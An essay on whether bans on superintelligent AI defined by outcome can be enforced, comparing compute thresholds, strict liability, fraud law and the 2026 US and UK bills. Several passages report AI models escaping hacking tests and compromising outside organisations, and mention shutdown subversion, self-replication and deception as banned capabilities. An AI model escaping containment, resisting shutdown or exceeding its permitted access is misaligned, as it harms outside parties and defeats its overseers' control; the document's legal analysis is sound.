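# Enforcing bans on AI capabilities that are defined by outcome rather than by technical specification

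## What it means to ban an AI capability by its outcome

An outcome-defined ban forbids AI systems for what they do, can do or risk causing, whatever their design. Members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament introduced two such bills in September 2026, one in each legislature. Both target superintelligence, which broadly means AI that surpasses humans in most or all cognitive fields, though their wording differs. Lawyers, legislators and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone could enforce such a law.

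A specification-defined ban instead uses a stated technical property as its test. Such a ban might read "no training run above 10²⁵ operations", whereas an outcome-defined ban might read "no system able to overthrow a government".

Officials can apply the clause about operations using arithmetic. Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations over the whole run is the training compute. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and passes 10²⁵ operations after about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Officials can do the same calculation if they have the chip count, the dates of the run and a fair estimate of how busy the chips were.

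The clause about overthrowing a government contains no measurable quantity, so someone has to decide what an overthrow is, how much human help the system may have, and how likely success must be before the system is "able". But the clause describes the danger more directly than a compute limit does. Training compute is only a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger. A weather model trained with 10²⁶ operations would break the compute clause although nobody fears it, while a smaller model trained by cleverer methods could be dangerous and still lawful. The American bill uses both kinds of clause. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what the system can do, and would pause other advanced development above 10²⁵ operations, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported.

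### Four meanings of "outcome"

A town that wants to get rid of dangerous dogs could write a specification, such as a ban on dogs over 40 kilograms. If it prefers to go by outcome, it still has to choose what the rule covers. It could punish the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. It could forbid any dog strong enough to kill a child, however gentle the dog is. It could act against a dog that chases people in the park, whether or not it bites anyone. Or it could fine an owner who keeps a fierce dog behind a broken fence, even if the dog is asleep.

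People who argue about AI bans use "outcome" for all of these. The clause about overthrowing a government splits in the same way.

| What "outcome" means | Model clause | When a breach occurs | What the authorities must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | No system may bring down a government | After the event | That the government fell and that the system caused it |
| A capability the system has | No system may be able to bring down a government | As soon as the system has the ability, perhaps during training and before anyone uses it | That the system could do something it has never done, from tests and expert inference |
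| An effect in use | No system may interfere with a government's work | While the system is running, whether or not damage follows | What the system did, from logs and witnesses |
| An unreasonable risk of harm | No one may take an unreasonable risk of building a system that could bring down a government | When the developer takes the risk, even if the system turns out harmless | How grave and likely the danger was, and what a sensible developer would have done about it |

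These moments can be far apart. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Suppose the law had forbidden AI that breaks into other people's computers. On the harm reading, OpenAI would have been in breach once Hugging Face suffered damage. On the effect reading, the break-in would have been enough, provided that a test counts as use. On the capability reading, the breach would have come earlier, when the models acquired the skill that the test was meant to measure. Under a risk clause, an investigator would have considered whether a careful company would have trusted the test environment to contain the models.

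Much of the disagreement over outcome bans comes from mixing these meanings. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez (2025) objected that a ban on whatever could lead to human extinction cannot be enforced until extinction has occurred. That is true of a clause about harm but not of one about capability, and the words "could lead to" suggest capability or risk. Hernandez prefers a ban on abilities such as autonomous replication, with a crisp threshold for each. That ban is also defined by outcome, though more narrowly and exactly, because it too depends on what a system can do. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the British bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes", and the bill's test is whether a system can cause serious damage to national security. Hernandez's objection about timing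 therefore does not apply to the British bill, though the objection about precision might.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated how exact a law should be, and they distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is fixed before people act, as with a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. A court or regulator decides what a standard requires when applying it to a case, as with the duty to drive with reasonable care. Drivers can check their speed against the limit as they drive, but they may not know whether 60 was careful in fog until a judge decides a year later.

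Standards adapt to new circumstances without new legislation. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which studied liability for AI harms under English private law, expects the meaning of "reasonable skill and care" to change as professionals adopt AI. This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, but it also means a company may learn what the standard required only after it has spent the money.

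Outcome bans tend to be standards and specification bans tend to be rules, but there are exceptions. A law against any system that copies itself to an outside server in even one of 1,000 trials of a named test would be defined by outcome, but it would be as much a rule as a speed limit. A law against training runs of "excessive" size would be based on a technical property, but it would be a standard because a court would have to decide what size is excessive. An argument for precision is therefore an argument for rules, and it needs a further step to become an argument against outcome bans.

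### Fault, and acting before or after harm

Most serious crimes have a mental element, which is the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the prosecution must prove. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a café, believing it is their own, has not stolen it. A person who throws bricks off a roof without looking down is reckless even if they mean no harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove a mental element. If a kettle with a manufacturing fault burns a customer, the maker is liable however careful it was.

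The choice between strict liability and requiring a mental element matters more for an outcome ban than for a compute limit. A company knows roughly how much computation it has bought, but it may not know what a model can do until the model has been trained and tested, and perhaps not even then. Strict liability would apply even to a developer that did not expect its model to have the banned capability. Requiring a mental element would spare that developer, but prosecutors would have to show what people inside the company intended, knew or chose to ignore.

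After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, another leading developer, reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. According to Mondaq's account, the details Anthropic released suggest that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests with it. A clause that required intent would not cover incidents with that cause, but a strict-liability clause would. Whether a recklessness clause covered them would depend on how careful the two firms had been. In the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the British bill by ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, the development offence requires either intent or "reckless disregard" of the risk. The American bill likewise reserves its longest prison terms for people who act recklessly.

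The other distinction is between enforcement before harm and enforcement after it. A food inspector who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can close the restaurant before any customer falls ill. A diner who has already fallen ill can sue, but the court can only award money for the injury, not undo it. The inspector acts after a breach of the hygiene rules but before the harm. A capability ban can be enforced at the same stage, because the breach is complete once the forbidden ability exists.

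Licensing starts even earlier, before any breach occurs. The American bill would require firms to submit plans to a new federal department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Damages and fines would do little good after a catastrophe on the scale the bill's sponsors fear, so the practical dispute is mostly about how early officials can act and on what evidence.

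### How the question arose

Hernandez's post appeared on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, when campaigners mostly spoke of banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could equal human reasoning. Hernandez was responding in part to another contributor, TsviBT, who had wondered whether fuzzy definitions of AGI were a problem, given that the legal system uses them all the time. Hernandez replied that wrong verdicts are tolerable in ordinary law but not under a ban of this kind.

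The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories came from across American politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security advisor. This breadth gave the demand political weight. But a criminal statute needs more than the shared goal that is enough for an open letter, because a court must be able to apply its wording to a defendant.

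ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti runs, wrote a UK bill with such wording, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported break-ins by their own models. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed later in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The clause about overthrowing a government is therefore close to one that legislators have proposed.

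### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither country has enacted its bill. In the United States, Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The Senate sent its bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent its bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, described the proposal as unlikely to pass.

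Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, urged her party to make a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban its top priorities from day one. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

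A Democratic majority can give the proposal hearings and perhaps a vote, which is much more than it had in September, but the majority may not back it. The bill comes from the party's progressive wing, and even some AI safety campaigners have held back from supporting it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". President Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. His administration has already ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

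In Britain, the obstacle to a ban is the government. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without ministers' backing, and such bills rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that the government would not support it but was leaving room for narrower national security measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

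The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principle, for 13 November, but it probably did not take place. On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a separate debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

Burnham has since changed his position, though not to support a ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point, and he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept: human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None of them prohibits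 building superintelligence. His overarching principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, still specifies an outcome rather than a technical design, so any government that tried to write it into law would face the same drafting problem as Sobel and Sanders.

### The positions

Hernandez and others who insist on measurable lines argue that a ban will work only if officials can test for a breach before any harm occurs, because company lawyers will find a way around anything looser. Defenders of outcome bans reply that the law has long punished fraud without listing the ways to commit it, and that courts can apply such laws. Critics of the bills object that definitions this broad leave developers unable to tell what is lawful and would cover useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Others would ban the outcome but add measurable triggers, such as a compute threshold or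 a capability test result, so that officials know when to step in.

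## The case that only measurable lines can be enforced

Katalina Hernandez argued for measurable lines in a post published on 20 September 2025. She trained as a lawyer, worked in corporate law at multinational technology firms and financial start-ups, and now does independent legal research on AI safety. She warned campaigners that weak drafting helps the companies' lawyers. The post drew about sixty comments, and in answering them she gave up part of her original claim.

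### Hernandez's argument

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticizes a definition that kept coming up among campaigners, in which AGI is whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If extinction is the test, a prosecutor can prove a violation only after everyone is dead. The paper concludes that the law has to act on the things that make extinction possible, while there is still time to stop them.

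She then answers the question about fuzzy definitions that TsviBT had raised in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* by comparing the consequences of mistakes. Society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, though this is a serious wrong, but if a court wrongly clears a system able to wipe out humanity, there may be nobody left to correct the error. She adds that many ordinary offences carry prison terms, which discourage people from testing where the line falls.

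She doubts that an AI ban would have that deterrent. The EU's AI Act already prohibits certain uses of AI and punishes violations mainly with fines. She expects legislators to copy it and treat a ban as a branch of product-safety law. Companies could then budget for the fines, as some do in other fields. Their in-house lawyers would identify the grey areas and find arrangements that looked compliant, much as multinationals do with tax. She calls this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

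So she wants the law to name precursor capabilities, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and to set an exact threshold for each, as nuclear treaties do for quantities of fissile material. Anyone who crossed a threshold would be strictly liable. Her examples of these capabilities are autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception, which she offers as illustrations, not formal proposals. She warns that if AI safety specialists don't define the capabilities and thresholds, policymakers will choose the most measurable proxy they can find, probably a compute cap, and the whole industry will optimise against it.

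Her point about survivable errors supports less than she concludes from it. If one wrong acquittal could be fatal, legislators have a reason to make the ban broad, and a broad ban can be loosely worded. An exact threshold also produces errors, and it repeats them. Exact wording reduces disputes about which side of the line a model falls on, but it doesn't put the line in the right place. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can copy itself in 5 trials out of 1,000, and the statute bans only models that can do so in 50 or more. Models that succeed in 5 to 49 trials would be dangerous but lawful, and no judge could correct that.

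Her forecast about fines has not held up so far. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for companies. ControlAI's draft for the British Parliament also creates criminal offences. Neither bill has passed, and a government that wanted a milder law could still follow the European approach. But she objects to fines because they are weak penalties, and a legislature can attach strong penalties to a loosely worded ban as easily as to an exact one.

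### Whether anyone proposes a ban on extinction

One commenter questioned the premise, saying that most of the proposals they had seen set limits on training compute or hardware. By the commenter's account, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim had probably been too broad. She had meant the language of advocacy and outreach, where people speak of preventing systems that could cause extinction. She said that a hard limit on chips was imperfect and that firms could get around it, but that officials could at least work with it.

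The published proposals mostly support the commenter, and the three described here all set rules that would apply before any extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is based on a limit on computation. Scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Two months after Hernandez's post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research.

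Another commenter thought Hernandez was judging a slogan as if it were a statute. The 1994 US gun law was known as the assault weapons ban, but its text listed models and physical features and restricted magazines holding more than ten rounds. Campaigners for an AI ban could likewise use a short phrase and leave the details to the drafters. Hernandez agreed that campaigns may talk about extinction, but she objected to campaigners having nothing to add when a legislator asks exactly what the law should forbid. She praised some advocates from the campaign group PauseAI for having an answer, which was to halt development at the current level of capability.

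Her narrower claim after this exchange is hard to dispute. A ban whose only test is extinction would be useless, and campaigners who want a law need to offer something more definite. Legislators in both countries have since received more definite bills, though these define superintelligence by capability and omit the numerical thresholds she asked for.

### The argument for strict liability

If prosecutors must prove intent, they have to find evidence that someone at the company meant to build the forbidden system or knew they were building it. The company controls most of that evidence, and a careful company will have years of safety reports to show that it meant well. Under strict liability, an investigator has to establish only that the model has the banned ability, and a firm that wants to avoid liability has to keep its models well short of that ability.

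Hernandez offers three existing laws as models. She says European regulators can fine a company for inadequate security alone under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A manufacturer is liable for a defective product under European product liability law even if it took all possible care. Supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence under US export-control law, whatever the supplier intended. She presents all three as liability for a risky state of affairs, regardless of outcome or intent. However, liability regardless of outcome and liability regardless of intent are separate features, and only part of one of these laws has both.

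The GDPR supports her on timing. Article 32 requires companies to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and a regulator can fine a company that has not done so even if nobody has stolen any data. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled out strict liability for GDPR fines in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen that regulators may fine a company only for an infringement it committed intentionally or negligently.

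Product liability works the other way round. Taking care is no defence, as she says, but the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A court therefore awards nothing until someone has suffered a loss, and she objects to that same timing in a ban on extinction. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer whose model behaved unexpectedly would surely try that defence.

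Export control comes closest to what she wants, though her description fits only its civil penalties. The US Commerce Department can impose these on a company that ships controlled software without a licence, even if the company did not know it needed one and no harm followed. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

These laws show that a legislature can penalise a dangerous situation before it causes harm, and that it need not require proof of fault. They give less support to her demand for exact wording. "Appropriate" security is a standard, and so is the EU test for a product defect, which is based on the safety people are entitled to expect. Of the three, only export control relies on long lists of technical parameters.

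Strict liability is a better reason for exact wording. It is fair to fine a driver for doing 75 in a 70 zone without asking what they intended, because they could see the sign and the speedometer. It would be much harsher to punish a driver, without proof of fault, for going at a speed that a court later judged excessive. If a law ignores what the developer knew, the developer needs to be able to find out where the line is. Hernandez also links the two, since she wants a line specific enough for strict liability to apply before a catastrophe rather than after it.

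Her wish for heavier penalties fits less well with strict liability. American courts are reluctant to impose long prison sentences on people who did not know the facts that made their conduct criminal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police had found a rifle altered to fire automatically, and its owner said he had never known it to do so. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle legally a machine gun, partly because the offense carried up to ten years in prison. A developer that did not know what its model could do would have a similar argument against a sentence twice as long.

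Congress could write strict liability explicitly into the statute, or it could separate civil from criminal enforcement, as export-control law does. Regulators could then stop a project, confiscate a model or impose a large civil penalty without proving fault, and only people who acted knowingly or recklessly could go to prison. ControlAI's draft already requires intent or reckless disregard for its development offence. Separating the two would give Hernandez most of what she wants from strict liability, since stopping the project matters more than punishing the people behind it.

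Strict liability also gives developers a reason not to test their models thoroughly, which she does not discuss. Thorough testing may produce evidence against a company that might otherwise never learn it had broken the law. Some developers will prefer not to look for violations unless the law makes testing compulsory or treats prompt reports leniently.

### Distance from harm and precision of wording

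Hernandez's objection about timing holds against a ban that applies only after harm has happened, but officials can enforce a ban on a capability, an effect in use or an unreasonable risk before any disaster. Her own GDPR example is a ban on risk, since it penalises a company for leaving data exposed even if nobody exploits it.

Her precursors are also capabilities. Autonomous replication, for instance, means that a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Her position is therefore closer to that of the bills' sponsors than her title suggests. Sanders and Casar name some precursors themselves, since their proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. She differs from them partly on how far back from the harm to draw the line, and partly on how exactly to word it. The model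 clauses in this table show that those choices are independent.

| Distance from the harm | Open wording | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Close | No system able to overthrow a government | No system that takes control in more than 1 in 100 runs of a named simulation |
| Further back | No system that deceives people systematically | No system that misreports its own actions in more than 1 in 100 runs of a named test |
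| Furthest back | No excessively large training run | No training run above 10²⁵ operations |

Moving down the table gives officials more time and usually an easier case to prove, but the ban catches more harmless systems and may miss dangerous ones. Moving to the right gives developers clearer notice, but it requires setting a number that may be wrong. Hernandez's point about extinction is a reason to move down, and she means her point about company lawyers as a reason to move right. But her precursors, as she words them, sit in the middle of the left-hand column, because "systematic" and "large-scale" are no more precise than the wording of the bills unless they are given numbers.

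She calls the compute cap a blunt proxy, even though it is measurable. She requires a line that officials can measure and that also tracks the danger closely, which is much harder to draw. Whether anyone can draw one depends on how well capability evaluations work.

Commenters gave examples of laws whose measurable criteria didn't match the danger they were meant to reduce. One argued that the assault weapons ban had largely failed to reduce gun violence because many of the listed features had little to do with how dangerous a gun was. Some of the hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful than the military-style rifles on the list. Hernandez had cited the same law for its clear drafting. Both can be right, because officials could apply the definitions even though they may have targeted the wrong features.

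PauseAI's lines have the same weakness, as their advocate admitted in a comment on the copy of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* in Hernandez's newsletter. The commenter described a ban on training any model with more than 10¹² parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The commenter thought these limits might be far too strict, or far too lax if better methods one day let people train a superintelligence on a desktop computer. The exam limit was certainly low, since OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, two and a half years before the comment. That limit suits a campaign to stop at roughly today's level, but it would be a poor definition of superintelligence.

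Some readers preferred to start with a line that was deliberately too broad. One argued that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so the law should cover more than it needs to and legislators should narrow it as knowledge improves. Waiting for an accurate definition would use up the time left to pass one, and the industry's lobby might grow stronger in the meantime. Hernandez agreed that nobody should wait for a perfect definition.

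The broadest suggestion was to treat every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable, for instance because its developers had trained it only on narrow data such as protein structures. A critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. Someone else pointed out that an exclusion can be exact even when the banned category is not. Nuclear weapons did not exist in 1925, for example, so nothing built to a 1925 design is one. Similarly, exempting models no more capable than those already in use might spare most of today's AI products from an outcome ban, and a legislature could do this without saying precisely where superintelligence begins.

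Another commenter distinguished AGI from superintelligence. They argued that if the law bans AGI, and the deaths would come from superintelligence well after that, then penalizing a company that has already built AGI could still prevent the disaster. The penalty would have to be ruinous, and someone would have to detect the breach. Hernandez first asked for a definition of AGI, and doubted that the people calling for a ban drew the distinction firmly.

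### Whether exact wording would restrain company lawyers

The longest exchange was about whether officials or lawyers would have the advantage. The commenter who had criticised the gun law thought that superintelligence would be stopped only if the leaders of the United States and China believed it would kill them and their children. Those leaders would then publish a list of forbidden activities, backed by the threat of military force, and would also forbid any new route to superintelligence so that nobody could exploit a gap in the list.

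Hernandez thought a ban would fail this way. Whatever the leaders feel, a company's lawyer will be told to find a way round the signed text. She also doubted that politicians would stand firm. People who had helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had told her that successive drafts grew weaker after feedback from the companies expected to sign it, even though the code was voluntary.

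Her evidence from Brussels is second-hand, and it counts against exact thresholds as much as against open wording. If companies can weaken a voluntary code, they can also press for a replication threshold of 50 in 1,000 instead of 5 in 1,000. Exact wording means that much of the dispute takes place during drafting rather than in court, and at that stage firms know more about their models than officials do. Her tax example has a similar problem. The multinationals she describes obey the law and have audited books to prove it, and a clearer legal limit lets a company operate close to it more safely.

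A lawyer working in Tokyo said from experience that Japan's National Tax Agency keeps some of its lines ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has broken the spirit of the law. According to the lawyer, the agency publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them when someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer suggested that an AI authority could do the same. Hernandez wondered whether such decisions were too subjective, and feared that companies would respond by moving their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The lawyer replied that any global treaty, however it was worded, would need the power to catch firms that moved abroad.

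## The case from fraud: law already bans conduct without listing the methods

Defenders of outcome bans point to crimes that people can commit by any method, usually fraud. A swindler may use a letter, a phone call or a computer-generated voice, and prosecutors charge the same offence each time. They argue that legislators can ban superintelligence without predicting how someone will build it, just as they can ban fraud without predicting the next swindle.

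### TsviBT's question

Hernandez was paraphrasing TsviBT in the question about fuzzy definitions that she answered. His March 2024 post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, is more tentative. He said he knew roughly nothing about policy, and he agreed that "AGI" and "trying to write an AGI" were hard to define. But he doubted that this ruled out a ban, because courts already decide things that nobody can observe directly. In a murder trial, the jury must decide what the killer intended and whether he reasonably believed his own life was in danger.

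The bans he imagined depend on what people are trying to do. A government might make it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. He did not expect the police to catch everybody, but he thought a ban would slow researchers down because they generally want to publish their work and have their society's approval. Hernandez estimates that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of the tax avoidance the law tries to stop, and she says an AGI ban could not tolerate that much evasion.

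TsviBT also mentioned laws against hacking, and English law supports his point. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to restore the forgery convictions of two men who had broken into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service. Forgery required a "false instrument", and the judges did not think a password held briefly in a computer's memory was one. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to seek unauthorised access to any program or data. The Act does not define "computer", and prosecutors still use it against techniques that did not exist in 1990. But they must prove that the hacker intended to get access and knew it was unauthorised.

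### Why fraud law leaves the method open

Lord Hardwicke, England's most senior judge in equity until 1756, gave the classic reason for not listing every method of fraud in a letter of 1759. If courts laid down exactly what counts as fraud, he wrote, the law would be "perpetually eluded by new schemes". Swindlers could read the list and use a method that wasn't on it.

England later tried more specific wording and had the trouble he predicted. The Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978 created separate offences for obtaining property, services and other benefits by deception. In *R v Preddy* (1996), the defendants had lied to get mortgages, which the lenders paid by electronic transfer. The House of Lords quashed the convictions because the defendants had not obtained property "belonging to another". The transfer had reduced the lender's bank balance and created a new balance for the borrower, so no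 property had passed between them. Parliament added an offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception within months, but again only after the existing law had failed.

The Fraud Act 2006 replaced most of these offences with a general offence of fraud. In *Preddy*, the precise wording of the old offence helped the defendants, although Hernandez thinks it is vague wording that helps company lawyers. No one doubted that the defendants were dishonest, but they escaped because banks had changed how they moved money since Parliament wrote the offence. AI developers change their methods much faster than banks do.

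### What prosecutors have to prove

Fraud law leaves the method of deception open but still limits what counts as an offence. The US mail and wire fraud statutes prohibit using the post or electronic communications to carry out "any scheme or artifice to defraud", with prison terms of up to 20 years in most cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the accused must have been trying to obtain money or property by false pretences. The prosecution must prove intent to defraud, and the falsehood must be material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the other person's decision. If a dealer lies to sell a car, a lie about its mileage is probably material, while one about his favourite football team probably is not.

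Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person in England can commit fraud by making a false representation, by failing to disclose information when the law requires it, or by abusing a position of financial trust. The prosecution must prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or to expose someone else to a loss. The intended gain or loss must be in money or other property, but it doesn't have to occur. The Act does not define dishonesty. Juries apply the standards of ordinary decent people to what the defendant knew or believed.

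The 2006 Act also makes it a crime to possess any article, including a computer program, for use in fraud, without listing the articles. Whether someone may lawfully possess a laptop or a stack of blank plastic cards therefore depends on what they are for. This resembles a ban on precursor capabilities, except that the test is the person's purpose rather than what the article can do.

### How American courts widened and narrowed the offence

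John Durland was president of the Provident Bond and Investment Company in the 1890s. His customers paid $10 at first and $5 a month afterwards for a bond. According to his circular, someone who had paid in $40 could get $60 back. Prosecutors said that he never meant to pay. His lawyers, claiming an "overwhelming avalanche of authority", replied that fraud required a lie about an existing fact, and that Durland had at worst planned to break a contract.

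In *Durland v. United States* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the statute covered promises about the future as well as lies about the present, because a narrower reading would "strip it of value". It added that a fraudster's letters need not be capable of deceiving anybody, as long as he thought they might help. But the Court also said that Durland would have been innocent, "no matter how visionary might seem the scheme", if he had honestly believed that the company could earn enough to pay its customers.

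Congress amended the mail fraud statute in 1909 to cover false promises, and prosecutors then applied it to more and more kinds of wrongdoing. By the 1980s they were using it against corrupt officials who had cheated the public of honest government, even if no member of the public had lost money. In one case, which concerned Kentucky's insurance business, prosecutors charged the defendants with depriving citizens of their right to have the state's affairs conducted honestly.

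The U.S. Supreme Court held in *McNally v. United States* (1987) that the federal mail fraud statute protected only money and property. Congress overrode that ruling a year later by extending the definition of fraud to schemes that deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services".

Those words caused more trouble when prosecutors used them against Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after hiding its losses. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court limited honest-services fraud to bribes and kickbacks, partly to keep the law from being unconstitutionally vague. Skilling had taken neither, although an appeals court later upheld his convictions on other grounds.

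Prosecutors had also argued that a person commits fraud by withholding information that someone needs to decide how to spend their money. The Court rejected this theory in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a case about a developer who helped rig bidding for building contracts in New York. The judges feared that almost any deception could be a federal crime if information alone counted as property. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* quotes a 2023 comment that the Court had "steadily narrowed" wire fraud for decades.

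Then in 2025 the Court unanimously upheld the fraud convictions in *Kousisis*. Stamatios Kousisis's company had won contracts to paint structures in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along. The painting was satisfactory and the state lost no money, but the majority held that a fraud is complete once someone has used a material lie to obtain money or property. Justice Gorsuch objected that this would make a criminal of a babysitter who lied about her record to get the job and then looked after the children well.

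Courts have had little difficulty with new methods of fraud since *Durland*. Most later disputes were about what the law protects, such as honest government or useful information, and whether the victim has to lose anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that before *Kousisis*, five federal appeals courts required an intended economic loss and four did not. So the same lie could be a crime in Philadelphia and lawful in New York, about 150 years after Congress passed the original mail fraud law. This history suggests that judges enforcing an AI ban would cope with an unfamiliar training method, and that most of the litigation would be about what "superintelligence" means.

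### Applying the elements to an AI developer

Suppose a company trains increasingly capable models after a ban takes effect, and prosecutors charge it with building superintelligence. Some elements of fraud have obvious counterparts in such a case, but others have none.

| Element of fraud | Counterpart in the AI case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A scheme | A development programme, with its staff, chips and training runs | Well |
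| A false statement | None, because a company could build the system openly | Badly |
| Materiality | A substantial contribution to the banned capability | Partly |
| Intent to defraud | Intent to build superintelligence | Well for deliberate projects, badly for accidents |
| Someone else's money or property | The safety of the public | Badly |

The most important difference between fraud and a ban on superintelligence is that fraud requires a false statement. Nearly every business tries to get money from other people, and deception is what separates a fraudster from a salesman. A company trying to build superintelligence hires researchers, buys chips and trains models just as lawful developers do, and only its goal is forbidden. The ban therefore has to rely on its definition of superintelligence to separate illegal projects from lawful ones, as fraud law relies on deception.

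Legislators could make deception part of some offenses by punishing companies that mislead inspectors or disguise a project. The American bill would go further. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, its penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions. But a company that publicly announced its project would deceive nobody, and the sponsors would certainly still want to stop it.

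Materiality would be useful in a ban. Firms that supply a data centre with electricity or meals contribute to whatever people build there. A requirement that the contribution be substantial would exclude them, much as materiality excludes the car dealer's lie about football. Courts would still have to decide what counts as substantial. The majority in *Kousisis* left open how important a lie must be, even though it relied on materiality to keep harmless lies out of the criminal courts.

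Durland's fraud also had identifiable victims, who could say what he had promised them and how much they had paid. Before a catastrophe, nobody could say that a particular AI system had taken anything from them. Criminal law does not always require such a victim, since drunk driving is an offence even on an empty road. But legislators had evidence from many crashes when they banned drunk driving, and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

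### What fraud supports, and what it does not

The comparison with fraud gives good support to a law against trying to build superintelligence by any technical means. Like fraud law, it would require proof of purpose without specifying the method. It could also apply before any harm occurred, just as fraud can be committed without causing a loss.

Fraud law gives much less support to a ban whose only test is what the finished system can do. Courts don't convict people of fraud merely because others lost money. Someone who ran Durland's hopeless scheme in good faith would have cost his customers just as much and committed no crime. Under a pure capability test, a developer who built a system with the banned capability in good faith would still be guilty.

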